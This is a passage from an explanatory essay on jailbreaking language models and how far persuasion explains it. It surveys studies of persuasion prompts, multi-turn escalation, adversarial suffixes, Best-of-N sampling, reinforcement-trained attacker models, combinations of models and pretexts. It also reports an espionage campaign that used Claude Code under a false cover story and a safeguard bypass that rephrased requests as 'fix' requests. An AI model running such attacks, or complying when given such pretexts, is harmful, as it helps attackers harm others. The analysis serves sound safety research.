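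The results also varied widely around the averages. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the shared-identity prompt for one substance raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the prompt.

### Why the effect looks smaller than in 2025

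In the GPT-4o mini study, which covered 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. That 39-point gain is more than twice the later study's 16 points, which might suggest that models have become less than half as persuadable.

The two studies differ in too many ways to support that. GPT-4o mini is a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. The first study tested requests for insults as well as for a regulated anaesthetic, and an insult is a much milder request. The second used a three-level grading scale and substances chosen for their intermediate refusal rates.

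The researchers also made their cues subtler, because they found that newer models comply far less often when they detect an attempt at persuasion, as they told Dolan. Some models mentioned the tactic in their reasoning, and one wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". In 2025 the researchers created time pressure by telling the model that it had only 60 seconds to help. For the newer models, they buried a countdown in a long list of dull technical details.

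So the later figure measures persuasion after the researchers had adapted their wording. With the old wording, the gain might have been smaller than 16 points, or even negative. That would be real progress against crude manipulation, but attackers can adapt their wording too. Measuring the trend reliably would require testing both generations of model with the same prompts, requests and grading, and preferably also with a second set of prompts tailored to each.

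### Other techniques, other models

The idea of testing models with human persuasion predates both studies. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, collected 40 techniques from decades of social science, ranging from logical appeals and storytelling to threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using whichever technique they named. With this rewriter, they produced 20 versions of each of 42 requests for every technique, and sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5. They then trained a second rewriter on the prompts that had worked. With up to ten tries per request, it succeeded on more than 92% of requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model.

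Developers have long since replaced those models, and allowing ten tries makes any attack look stronger. But the team counted only answers with the highest harm score, and their prompts outperformed attacks that used a computer to search for strings of gibberish. Ordinary, readable prose could evidently be as dangerous as attacks that took technical skill to produce.

Many later studies make it hard to separate the effect of persuasion from that of repeated attempts. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam rewrote 520 harmful requests in seven ways, one for each of Cialdini's principles of persuasion, and tried them on six open models. They counted a request as successful if any of its seven versions worked, but sent the plain request only once. Measured this way, the success rate rose from 19% to 72% on Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and from 0.8% to 29% on Microsoft's Phi-4.

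The formula for repeated tries gives a rough ceiling on what seven independent repeats of the plain request could achieve. For Vicuna it is

1 − (1 − 0.194)^7 ≈ 78%,

so repetition alone could account for the whole gain. The same goes for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. For Phi-4 the ceiling is only about 5%, so the rewriting must have helped, as it must have on Llama 2 and Gemma 3. But the experiment had no rewrites without persuasion, so it can't show that the persuasive element was responsible. An older attack called PAIR, in which one model revises its prompts by trial and error with no theory of persuasion, did better on five of the six models.

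A stricter test is whether a technique with a known effect on people has the same effect on models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) applies this test to door-in-the-face, the reverse of foot-in-the-door. The requester asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment, this raised people's compliance from 16.7% to 50%.

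Jordan wrote 60 questions that each asked for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, such as which institution best fits a given criticism. Such requests carry little danger, but models often decline them. Nine models received each question on its own and, in separate conversations, after an exaggerated version that they nearly always declined.

| Model | Asked directly | After declining the larger request |
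|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The technique made no statistically significant difference to GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash, and it backfired on Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the three models that Meincke and colleagues had found susceptible to all seven principles. A model that responds to one human technique may not respond to another, and models with similar refusal rates can react in opposite ways.

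The technique also failed as a jailbreak. Jordan repeated the test on six of the models, using requests that each model had sometimes refused in public benchmarks, and found no significant increase in compliance for any model. Claude Opus 5, whose compliance had increased most with the retreat in the earlier test, now complied 13 percentage points less often. Most of the requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, rather than an opinion.

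In Jordan's controls, all nine models became less likely to answer a question, by about 18 points on average, when the conversation began with a harmless factual question on the same topic. A researcher who used such a conversation as the baseline, instead of asking the question directly, would overstate the effect of persuasion.

### Escalation over several turns

Foot-in-the-door is the simplest case of multi-turn escalation, in which an attacker reaches a forbidden request by small steps, each close to the last. The reading assistant, for example, must not reveal how a detective novel ends. A reader might first ask it about the book's themes, then about each suspect's motives, then which alibis hold up, and finally who that leaves. The final question asks for the ending while hardly mentioning it.

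In 2024 three Microsoft researchers, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, described a sustained attack of this kind called Crescendo. It starts with a general question about the topic and builds each new request on the model's own replies. The final message can look innocent by itself because it refers back to earlier text instead of spelling out the request. The helpful answers already in the conversation also make another one more likely. Jordan cites average success rates of 84% to 94% for attacks that escalate from innocent to harmful requests.

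An early refusal seems to make an attack less likely to succeed. In one set of multilingual tests that Jordan cites, attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. Some of the gap probably arises because the requests models refuse at once are also the hardest to get through later.

Researchers have since tried to automate the whole conversation. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to attack others over up to five turns. Before each message, it wrote an analysis of how the target had reacted to the previous one, then named the tactic it would use from the 40 techniques Zeng's team had collected. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a larger reward for succeeding early. Its success rate averaged 87.3% across four open models from 2023 and 2024, with seven to nine billion parameters each.

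That number is weaker evidence for persuasion than it looks. TROJail, a rival method that learns from whole conversations but has no list of persuasion tactics, reached 86.2% in the same tests. PsychJail's first message succeeded on 63% to 71% of requests, depending on the target, so most of its successes involved no escalation. It relied mainly on storytelling and logical appeals, and never used 13 of the 40 techniques, including reciprocity. Commitment and relationship tactics produced 7.8% of its successes on one target and at most 2.5% on the others. The reward for speed may explain some of this, since slow tactics had less chance to succeed.

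Liu and Lin (2025), in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, go further, claiming that attackers can manipulate a model's "psychological state". Their system first asks the target harmless questions, such as how it would handle a quarrel between colleagues, and scores the answers on five personality traits commonly used in psychology. It then picks a strategy to suit the most pronounced trait, such as intimidation by an authority for a very agreeable model, and plans a conversation around it. The paper reports an average success rate of 88.1% across 100 harmful requests and five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, although the five rates it lists average 89.9%. The attack still succeeded in 77.5% of cases against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

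Tailoring the attack seemed to matter. In tests on targets given particular personalities by the researchers, the success rate fell from 88% to about 53% when the system skipped the profiling and used random or fixed strategies. But profiling may help only because it reveals which kinds of prompt a model tends to follow. As evidence of deeper manipulation, Liu and Lin report that the targets' later answers expressed more self-doubt and looser values, but a model that was just continuing the role set up in the conversation would give similar answers. Liu and Lin themselves describe the personality traits as a useful heuristic rather than a definitive map.

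*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* gives better evidence that the conversation itself matters. Reasoning models talked other models into harmful answers, but the same requests produced hardly any harmful output when the researchers made them directly. The attacker's skill mattered too. When the researchers replaced the reasoning model with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it writes, and gave it the same instructions, only four of 900 answers received the highest harm score.

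### A false identity in a real attack

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

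As a pretext, the attackers posed as staff of a legitimate cybersecurity firm running defensive tests, which was plausible because real testers ask for much the same help. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that looked routine when Claude received them one at a time. Unlike escalation, which leads a model to the harmful goal gradually, this was meant to hide the whole operation from Claude.

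The case shows that capable attackers use social engineering on models outside the laboratory, and that it can contribute to real break-ins. But unlike the experiments, the case has no control condition. Nobody knows how often Claude would have carried out the same small tasks without a cover story, so the case can't show how much the false identity helped.

### Why persuasion might work

Meincke and colleagues suggest that the effect arises in two stages of training. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours, keep their commitments and treat their own group more leniently than strangers, and a model learns these patterns by learning to predict such text. Later, human raters reward it for being polite and cooperative, which may also teach it to give in to social pressure. The team consider this the most plausible explanation but say they don't know exactly why persuasion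 works.

The researchers told Dolan that models were more likely to do something if the prompt said that a survey of people favoured it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. This fits the first stage, because human writing contains many examples of people following other people and very few of anyone following a poll of chatbots. The social-proof prompt in *Call Me A Jerk* cited other models and raised compliance only from 90% to 96%, although there was little room for it to rise further.

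None of these experiments tested the explanation directly, because the researchers varied the prompts and not the training. To find out how much of the effect comes from human text and how much from the raters, they would need to vary the training, for example by comparing a base model with the chatbot made from it, or by training two copies of a model with different rewards for agreeableness.

Simpler explanations are also possible, particularly for commitment, the strongest principle. Jordan describes the commitment prompts of 2026 as built on scripted prior compliance, meaning that the researchers supplied the earlier helpful answer. The model may then have answered the next question through in-context learning, which does not require a tendency towards consistency. An expert's endorsement puts pressure on the model, but it is also evidence that the request is legitimate. An appeal to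 help a friend may simply strengthen one of the competing objectives that safety training leaves in place.

Meincke's team also infer that the susceptibility lies deeper than explicit reasoning, since persuasion worked on models that reason first. But all three models had reasoning switched on throughout, so the study can't show whether reasoning made them easier or harder to persuade. The team call the vulnerability "sociological, not technical". Their results support the view that an attacker needs no technical skill, but don't show that a technical defence would fail, because the experiment compared ways of asking, not defences.

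## Where the comparison with deceiving people breaks down

Many successful jailbreaks would not persuade a person. Language models have answered harmful requests after receiving a string of random word fragments, which would not get a receptionist to open the door. Jailbreaks therefore can't all be social engineering, and it is unclear whether the comparison explains even the readable ones.

### Suffixes that nobody can read

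Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a computer search to find text that makes a model comply when it follows a harmful request. These adversarial suffixes mixed words, fragments and punctuation, and made no sense to a reader. The search adjusted the suffix to minimise

−log P( agreeing opening | request + suffix ),

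which falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Like the attacks that supply the first tokens of an answer, this relies on the model's tendency to carry on as it began. The search needs the model's weights, because they let a program estimate how each change to the suffix will alter the probability. A con artist has no comparable way to measure how a word affects the listener.

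The team ran the search on small open models, using 25 requests. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they could not see, using 388 other requests, and counted a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked.

| Model | Plain request | With suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
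| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

Researchers call it transfer when an attack developed on one model works on another. Zou's team suggest that GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, the main model used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Very long searches made the suffixes transfer less well, apparently because the suffixes came to fit the quirks of the models used in the search.

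All these models are now obsolete, and estimates of the attack's strength varied widely even for models of that time. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates ranging from 23.7% to 88% on one small Llama 2 model, and suggests that developers have probably trained newer models to resist such a well-known attack. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that optimised suffixes succeed less often on larger models.

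Transfer between model families has also weakened. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes placed in material that an AI agent reads while it works. Suffixes optimised for many tasks on the small Qwen3-4B succeeded 48% of the time on that model and 36% on the larger Qwen3-32B. They mostly failed on other companies' models, although they succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

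Researchers still use this approach. *Claudini* (2026) describes how automated AI research found stronger search algorithms. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that unreadable text found by automated search got past safety classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the search took hundreds of thousands of queries.

### Random variations and thousands of tries

Best-of-N jailbreaking works without a cover story or access to the model's weights. The attacker makes random changes to the characters of a request, leaving it readable, and sends new variations until one gets a harmful answer. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried this with 159 requests, making up to 10,000 attempts at each. They got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. A single unaltered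 request to Claude worked 0.6% of the time.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the result, because after 500 tries on each of three models, the variations had succeeded at least three and a half times as often as the unaltered request. Yet they contained no flattery, argument or false identity, and random changes to images and recorded speech worked too. When the team reused a successful variation, the model gave a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so the changes had improved the attacker's odds without making compliance the most likely outcome.

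The success rate rose with the number of tries N roughly as a power law:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b),

where a sets the starting level and b the rate of improvement. Claude's rate was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, which corresponds to a b of about 0.28. On that curve, each tenfold increase in tries nearly halves the left side, so 100,000 tries would succeed on about 88% of requests.

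The curve comes from the tail of very resistant requests that Schaeffer and colleagues found. They proved that it appears when the density of requests with a single-try success rate of p is proportional to p^(b−1) for very small p. A smaller b means that more requests almost never succeed. The same kind of curve describes how often models solve mathematics problems over repeated attempts, so it is not specific to jailbreaking. The jailbreaking curve did not appear for a small Llama 3 model, on which every request eventually succeeded.

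Even the power law is now in dispute. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models the chance that one answer is harmful as

p = e^(−α − η/T),

where α is the request's own resistance, η is a random obstacle that differs between variations, and T is the setting for how randomly the model picks words. Averaging over requests gives a curve whose b rises slowly with N. When fitted to no more than 100 variations per request, the model predicted results for 10,000. Most of the experiments added noise to the numerical form of the prompt instead of its letters, and all used small open models. If b does rise, forecasts from short tests will understate what a patient attacker can achieve. Hughes and colleagues did find that their forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

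Blind variation is also less efficient than learning from failed attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared it with an attacking model that studied each result before trying again. With the same number of queries, the adaptive attacker got a GPT-5 model to break its developer's instructions more often.

### What trained attackers learn

Reinforcement learning can show which attacks emerge when researchers reward success and provide no human examples. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained a small model to talk a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, into using software tools in ways it would normally refuse, such as sending out private data. The attacker could converse over several turns, but it mostly settled on short phrases resembling instructions. On the hardest tasks held back from training, it succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared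 with 1.7% for the baseline.

That is evidence against persuasion as the natural way to attack a model, but the training penalised gibberish, so unreadable attacks had little chance to emerge. PsychJail, the trained attacker that relied on storytelling and logical appeals, had to pick its tactics from a list of persuasion techniques, so both designs limited what the attackers could discover.

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, wrote a false search result in the style of its target's chain of thought, and the target treated the planted text as its own earlier reasoning. This resembles a pretext, but an attacker can't send a person a message that the person will mistake for their own thinking.

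Learned attacks transfer unevenly between models. Nellessen and Kachman's attacker succeeded 56.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used in its training, but almost never on some other models. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attacker trained against a small Qwen model succeeded 91% of the time on that model and 42% on others. An attacker trained against the more resistant GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 80% of the time on that model and 72% on others, so training against a harder target produced more general tactics.

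*Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested how well a prompt-injection attacker transfers to a current frontier model. After training against GPT-5.6 Terra, the attacker succeeded within ten tries 45.0% of the time on that model, but only 7.3% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the family. That 7.3% is still a starting point for further training, since the same attacker's success rate on Terra was 6.1% before it trained there.

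### How the target's situation differs

Some differences concern the circumstances of the attack and would remain even if models responded to every social cue as people do.

| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts | Remembers a suspicious caller | Usually starts each conversation afresh |
| Checking a story | Can telephone a colleague | Has only the prompt, unless the developer supplies tools |
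| Cost of a failed try | Takes the attacker's time and risks exposure | Often a fraction of a cent |
| Variety of targets | Employees differ | Every attacker meets the same model |
| Training | Reaches people one by one and fades | Can reach every hosted copy at once |
| Stamina | Tires and gets distracted | Does not tire |

The first three differences favour attackers, especially in combination. A receptionist would soon recognise somebody who had tried a hundred stories. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 trying 100 variations of each request on GPT-4o, and succeeded with half the requests. During GPT-Red's training, the attacker could practise against its target, and the system discarded those conversations before the real attempt. A provider can keep records of past conversations, but its model can't use them unless the provider gives it access.

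Copies of a model are identical, which helps both attackers and defenders. A prompt that works on a hosted model may work wherever people use that model, while a story that fools one employee may fail on the next. An attacker can also practise privately on a similar open model. But retraining can fix the weakness everywhere the company runs the model, whereas an employer can't retrain all its staff at once. Developers of open models can't update copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI has used increasingly strong automated attackers in training each production model since GPT-5.2, and Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 its most robust model yet against prompt injection, though they say that robustness remains far from solved.

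Not getting tired helps a language model resist manipulation less than it seems. The model responds to its thousandth conversation as it would to its first, but a very long prompt can weaken its refusals within a single conversation, as in many-shot jailbreaking.

### Jailbreaks as adversarial examples

A rival view is that jailbreaks are adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a machine-learning model produce errors. Researchers have known about this problem in image classifiers since 2013. A change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, and nobody would call that persuasion.

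Zou and colleagues compared attacks on language models with attacks on image classifiers and drew a pessimistic conclusion about defences. The best defences for image classifiers need a lot of computation, reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures and usually stop only a narrowly defined attack, so developers almost never use them. Feng and colleagues, who built PsychJail, start instead from the premise that models are also vulnerable to human-like persuasion.

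A jailbreak written for one model can also work on another. If jailbreaks are social engineering, a good pretext should work on any model that has learned from human writing, but if they are adversarial examples, transfer should depend on how similarly the two models process text.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the second prediction with a simple network, f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ turns an input x into a list of internal numbers and w combines them into an output. A second network that rotates this list and adjusts w to compensate gives the same output for every input, so any change to x affects both networks equally. But a change δ made directly to the internal numbers adds w · δ to the first output and w · Qδ to the second, where Q is the rotation. With 4,096 internal numbers and a random rotation, the strongest such attack on the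 first network typically has less than 2% of its effect on the second. In experiments on language models, attacks on internal numbers mostly failed to transfer, while text suffixes sometimes transferred completely.

Persuasive prompts are text too, so transfer alone doesn't show which view is right. The factors that predict transfer are more informative. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes for each of four small models. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. A better predictor was how far the suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others, which would be odd if they worked the way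 cover stories do.

Readable jailbreaks show a similar pattern. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 strategies, each on 313 requests, against 20 open models. They measured the similarity of two models by how often both represented the same harmless prompts as close neighbours. A jailbreak that worked on one model was more likely to work on another the stronger it was on the first and the more similar the two models were. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers also increased transfer between them. These results favour the adversarial view, but not decisively, because models that represent text similarly may also have learned the same social habits.

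The views also differ on what training against known tactics should achieve. Organisations train staff on the assumption that someone who understands flattery will recognise it in new words. Experience with adversarial examples suggests that a model will resist attacks similar to those in its training and little else. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 completely resisted a familiar attack that presented harmful examples as plain questions and answers, but that the same content in a different structure succeeded 58% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also warn that models overfit to fixed collections of attacks, so they train their attacker and defenders against each other.

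Still, some newer models detect flattery from users, which suggests they have learned more than particular wordings. People also generalise imperfectly, and an employee who distrusts strange emails may believe the same story over the phone.

Greater ability seems to help models resist both human-like attacks and optimised suffixes. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran four human-like attacks across more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models. Success depended on the gap between the two models' scores on a general test, and fell sharply once the target scored higher. They forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. Extended reasoning helped a large Qwen model slightly against optimised suffixes, cutting the success rate of suffixes built to work across tasks from 30% to 22%.

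Attacking models' success in the 600 pairings correlated most strongly with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology. This fits the social-engineering view but is limited evidence for it, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in most, and all four attacks imitated human methods. Making target models more capable does not end jailbreaking either, because capable models are also better attackers. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier GPT-5 model.

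### What "persuaded" describes

The experiments with matched prompts showed that social cues made models more likely to comply, which is enough to call the models "persuaded" in a purely behavioural sense. Using the word to explain why they complied also implies that the cues work because of their social meaning, which is a stronger claim.

A jailbreak's resemblance to social engineering is weak evidence that it works the way deceiving a person does. Giarrusso and colleagues class requests in capital letters as simulated authority because capitals can look like a command, and repeated instructions as persuasion because repetition looks like insistence. But Best-of-N jailbreaking succeeded with random changes to prompts, including random capitals, that weren't meant to convey authority. Sampling many responses to the same prompt can also succeed, even though the model sees the request only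 once each time.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied successful jailbreaks of a small Llama model by measuring activity along the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal just before the model began its answer. A role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal active, a pattern Zhao and colleagues had already found. Prompts reworded by another model suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. Requests disguised as computer code suppressed both.

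Deception would best describe the reworded and disguised requests, since the model no longer represented them as harmful, but it describes the role-play poorly, because the model still represented the harm. Unreadable suffixes also work by pushing activations away from refusal, so a story and a meaningless string can have much the same effect. Social meaning could still have a separate effect. Testing for it would require comparing the network's activations on a persuasive prompt and its matched control, which Chua's team did not do.

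The harm signal returned strongly during the answers to the role-play and reworded prompts, and more weakly for the code. The model kept writing anyway, whereas an employee who realised halfway through a call that they were being deceived would probably hang up.

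## Requests whose harm depends on who is asking

Some requests contain nothing harmful for a model to detect. A programmer who asks for help finding flaws in a piece of software may want to repair them or to break in, and may use the same words either way. Whether helping is harmful depends on who is asking and why, and the model usually has only the user's word for both. An attacker can therefore use a pretext, a false claim that would make the request acceptable if it were true.

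### Dual use and unverifiable intent

Help is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Dual-use help is common in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes defenders using generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code, and attackers using it to write convincing phishing messages and to test whether malicious software escapes detection.

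The outputs can look alike too. *Hacking with AI* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, noted that the code and emails useful in many phases of an attack closely resemble those useful for harmless tasks. A safeguard that checks only the text will therefore let some attackers through, block some honest users, or both.

Suppose the publisher of the detective novel allows the reading assistant to reveal the ending only to its proofreaders. An impatient reader can claim to be proofreading the book and ask who the murderer is, using the same words as a real proofreader. The assistant can't tell the two apart from the message, however carefully it studies it.

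Some arithmetic shows how little a cover story proves. Let π be the share of people making a request who mean harm. If attackers tell a certain story with probability a, and honest users say the same thing with probability d, then the share of attackers among those who say it is

aπ / ( aπ + d(1 − π) ).

If attackers and honest users are equally likely to make a claim about who they are, the claim carries no information about intent. Suppose one requester in 1,000 means harm, every attacker claims to be a security tester, and half the honest users say the same. Attackers then make up about 2 in 1,000 of those making the claim, so it is very weak evidence of bad intent. If the claim is replaced with a proof of identity that half the honest users can supply but only one attacker in 100 can, attackers make up about 1 in 50,000 of those who supply it, which is the argument for verified access.

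Without such proof, the developer has to choose one policy for everyone who sends the same words. If B is the benefit of answering an honest user and H the extra harm from answering an attacker, answering does more good than harm on average when

(1 − π) · B > π · H.

With one attacker in 1,000, answering is worthwhile unless H is more than 999 times B. A developer can therefore reasonably let a model explain a common programming error but not help with a weapon, even if the same share of requesters means harm in both cases. H counts only the extra harm, so it is small if the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere. Nobody can measure B, H or π precisely, and the formula ignores partial answers. But it separates the question of whether a model gave an answer it was supposed to withhold from the question of whether the answer made anyone more dangerous, which people often confuse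 when arguing about jailbreaks.

### Harm assembled from harmless parts

An attacker can also get a forbidden answer without sending any suspicious request. Suppose the novel has twelve suspects, and the assistant will discuss alibis but not name the murderer. A reader asks about each suspect in a separate conversation and learns that eleven have sound alibis, so the twelfth must be the murderer. An honest reader might have asked any one of those questions, and no single answer gives away the ending.

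*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a version of this that uses more than one model. The attacker breaks a harmful task into subtasks, then gives each to the model best suited to it. A capable, well-aligned model might do the difficult but innocent parts, while a weaker model that doesn't refuse does the easy but malicious ones.

The following invented figures show why this can work so well. The task has one part of each kind, and the attacker needs both.

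| | Difficult, innocent part | Easy, malicious part | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model alone | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Weaker model alone | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Each part sent to the better model | 90% | 90% | 81% |

A tester who examined either model alone would find almost no successful misuse, because the capable model refuses and the weaker one lacks the skill.

Jones and colleagues tested pairs of models on four kinds of output: code with security holes, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. The pairs produced these at much higher rates than either model did alone. The team conclude that even a perfectly aligned frontier model could enable misuse without ever producing a malicious output, and that safety testers should look beyond single models.

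This attack is harder for the capable model's developer to prevent than an ordinary jailbreak. The model has done nothing its safety training was meant to prevent, so more training of the same kind won't help. Refusing the innocent subtasks would stop the attack, but honest users would also lose help with difficult work. The capable model's contribution shrinks as weaker models improve, because the attacker needs less help with the difficult parts.

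GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* describes a February 2026 incident in which a person with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on poorly protected devices. GAO doesn't say how the attacker divided the work, or whether any single service would have refused the whole job. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers did split their operation into routine-looking tasks, but they gave them to a single model.

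Splitting has also become easier to do at scale, because a person no longer has to carry each fragment from one phase to the next. In 2024, DFRLab saw no evidence that language models could carry out several phases of a cyberattack without human help. By late 2026, GAO listed AI agents that do this with minimal human input as an emerging trend.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over dual use took one of the most capable AI models off the market for more than two weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

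Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model refused to review code for security issues but complied when asked to fix the code. While fixing it, the model identified several vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The US government learned of the report, and on 12 June it issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic, like its model, could not verify who its users were. It had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

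Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the concern to be that somebody had found a way to jailbreak the model.

There is a reasonable case for that concern. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If a small change of wording could get past some of those safeguards within three days of release, officials had reason to ask what other abilities rewording could expose, and an attacker could do damage before they had an answer.

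Anthropic replied that the technique had unlocked nothing dangerous. It first described the vulnerabilities as minor, relatively simple and already known. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it named in its test could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, so H, in the terms used above, was close to zero.

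That is strong evidence about those particular flaws but weaker evidence about the technique, because the same wording might also have worked on software with flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but its account describes no test on harder code. The testing before launch offers some reassurance. The company, the US and UK governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak.

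Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. But it also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard were applied to every company.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July with an extra classifier trained to block the reported technique. The decision doesn't show who was right, since officials may have accepted Anthropic's account of the risk or relied on the new classifier. Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so for those flaws the change may have affected which model answers more than what a user can learn.

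### When rewording is a jailbreak

Three parties assessed the same few prompts differently. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped create Microsoft's programme of rewards for reporting software flaws, thought the Amazon researchers had not bypassed anything. Anthropic called the technique a minor jailbreak, and the government treated it as grounds for a recall.

The formal definition from the *SoK* survey doesn't settle the question. The answer fulfilled the intent behind the original request, because a repair shows where the flaw was. But the definition requires the original request to be harmful, and a request to review code for security issues usually isn't. If the refusal was a false positive, the rewording only got an honest user the help the model should have given at once.

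This is a good argument for Moussouris's position. Engineers ask for repairs every day, and someone who says "fix" and wants the code fixed isn't disguising anything. If such a request counts as a bypass, so do many ordinary software maintenance requests.

Anthropic had designed its classifiers to block requests that could be either defensive or offensive, such as requests to find vulnerabilities. Under that policy, the safeguards should have withheld the information however the user asked for it. Anthropic could therefore call the technique a jailbreak and still describe the work it made possible as routine defence.

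The detective novel example illustrates the distinction. As before, the publisher lets only proofreaders learn the ending, and the assistant has already refused to name the murderer.

| What the reader does next | What the assistant reveals | Is it a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the book's themes | Nothing secret | No, because the reader now wants something else |
| Asks it to correct a summary that names the wrong murderer | The murderer | Yes, because the rule covers the ending however the reader asks |
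| Truthfully claims to be a proofreader | The murderer | No, because proofreaders may know |
| Falsely claims to be a proofreader | The murderer | Yes, because the rule excludes this reader |

The request to correct a summary resembles the request to fix code, because both use a repair to get the model to reveal something it would not state outright. Whether that matters depends on what the rule was for. A publisher who only wanted to stop the assistant from spoiling the book unasked might not mind the correction.

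A true claim to be a proofreader and a false one can be worded identically, so a judge who sees only the conversation cannot tell which is a jailbreak, however clear the policy. Published attack success rates are therefore most informative for requests that a developer would refuse to everybody. For dual-use requests, a high rate may mean that the safeguards are weak, or that the model is serving its intended users.

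Disputes like the one over Fable 5 would be easier to resolve with two facts. The first is whether the developer would have objected to the same answer if the user had asked for it plainly, which helps determine whether the prompt is a jailbreak. The second is what the answer added to help already available, which helps determine whether the prompt is a cause for concern. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that includes this second fact among its criteria.

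### GAO's covert tests

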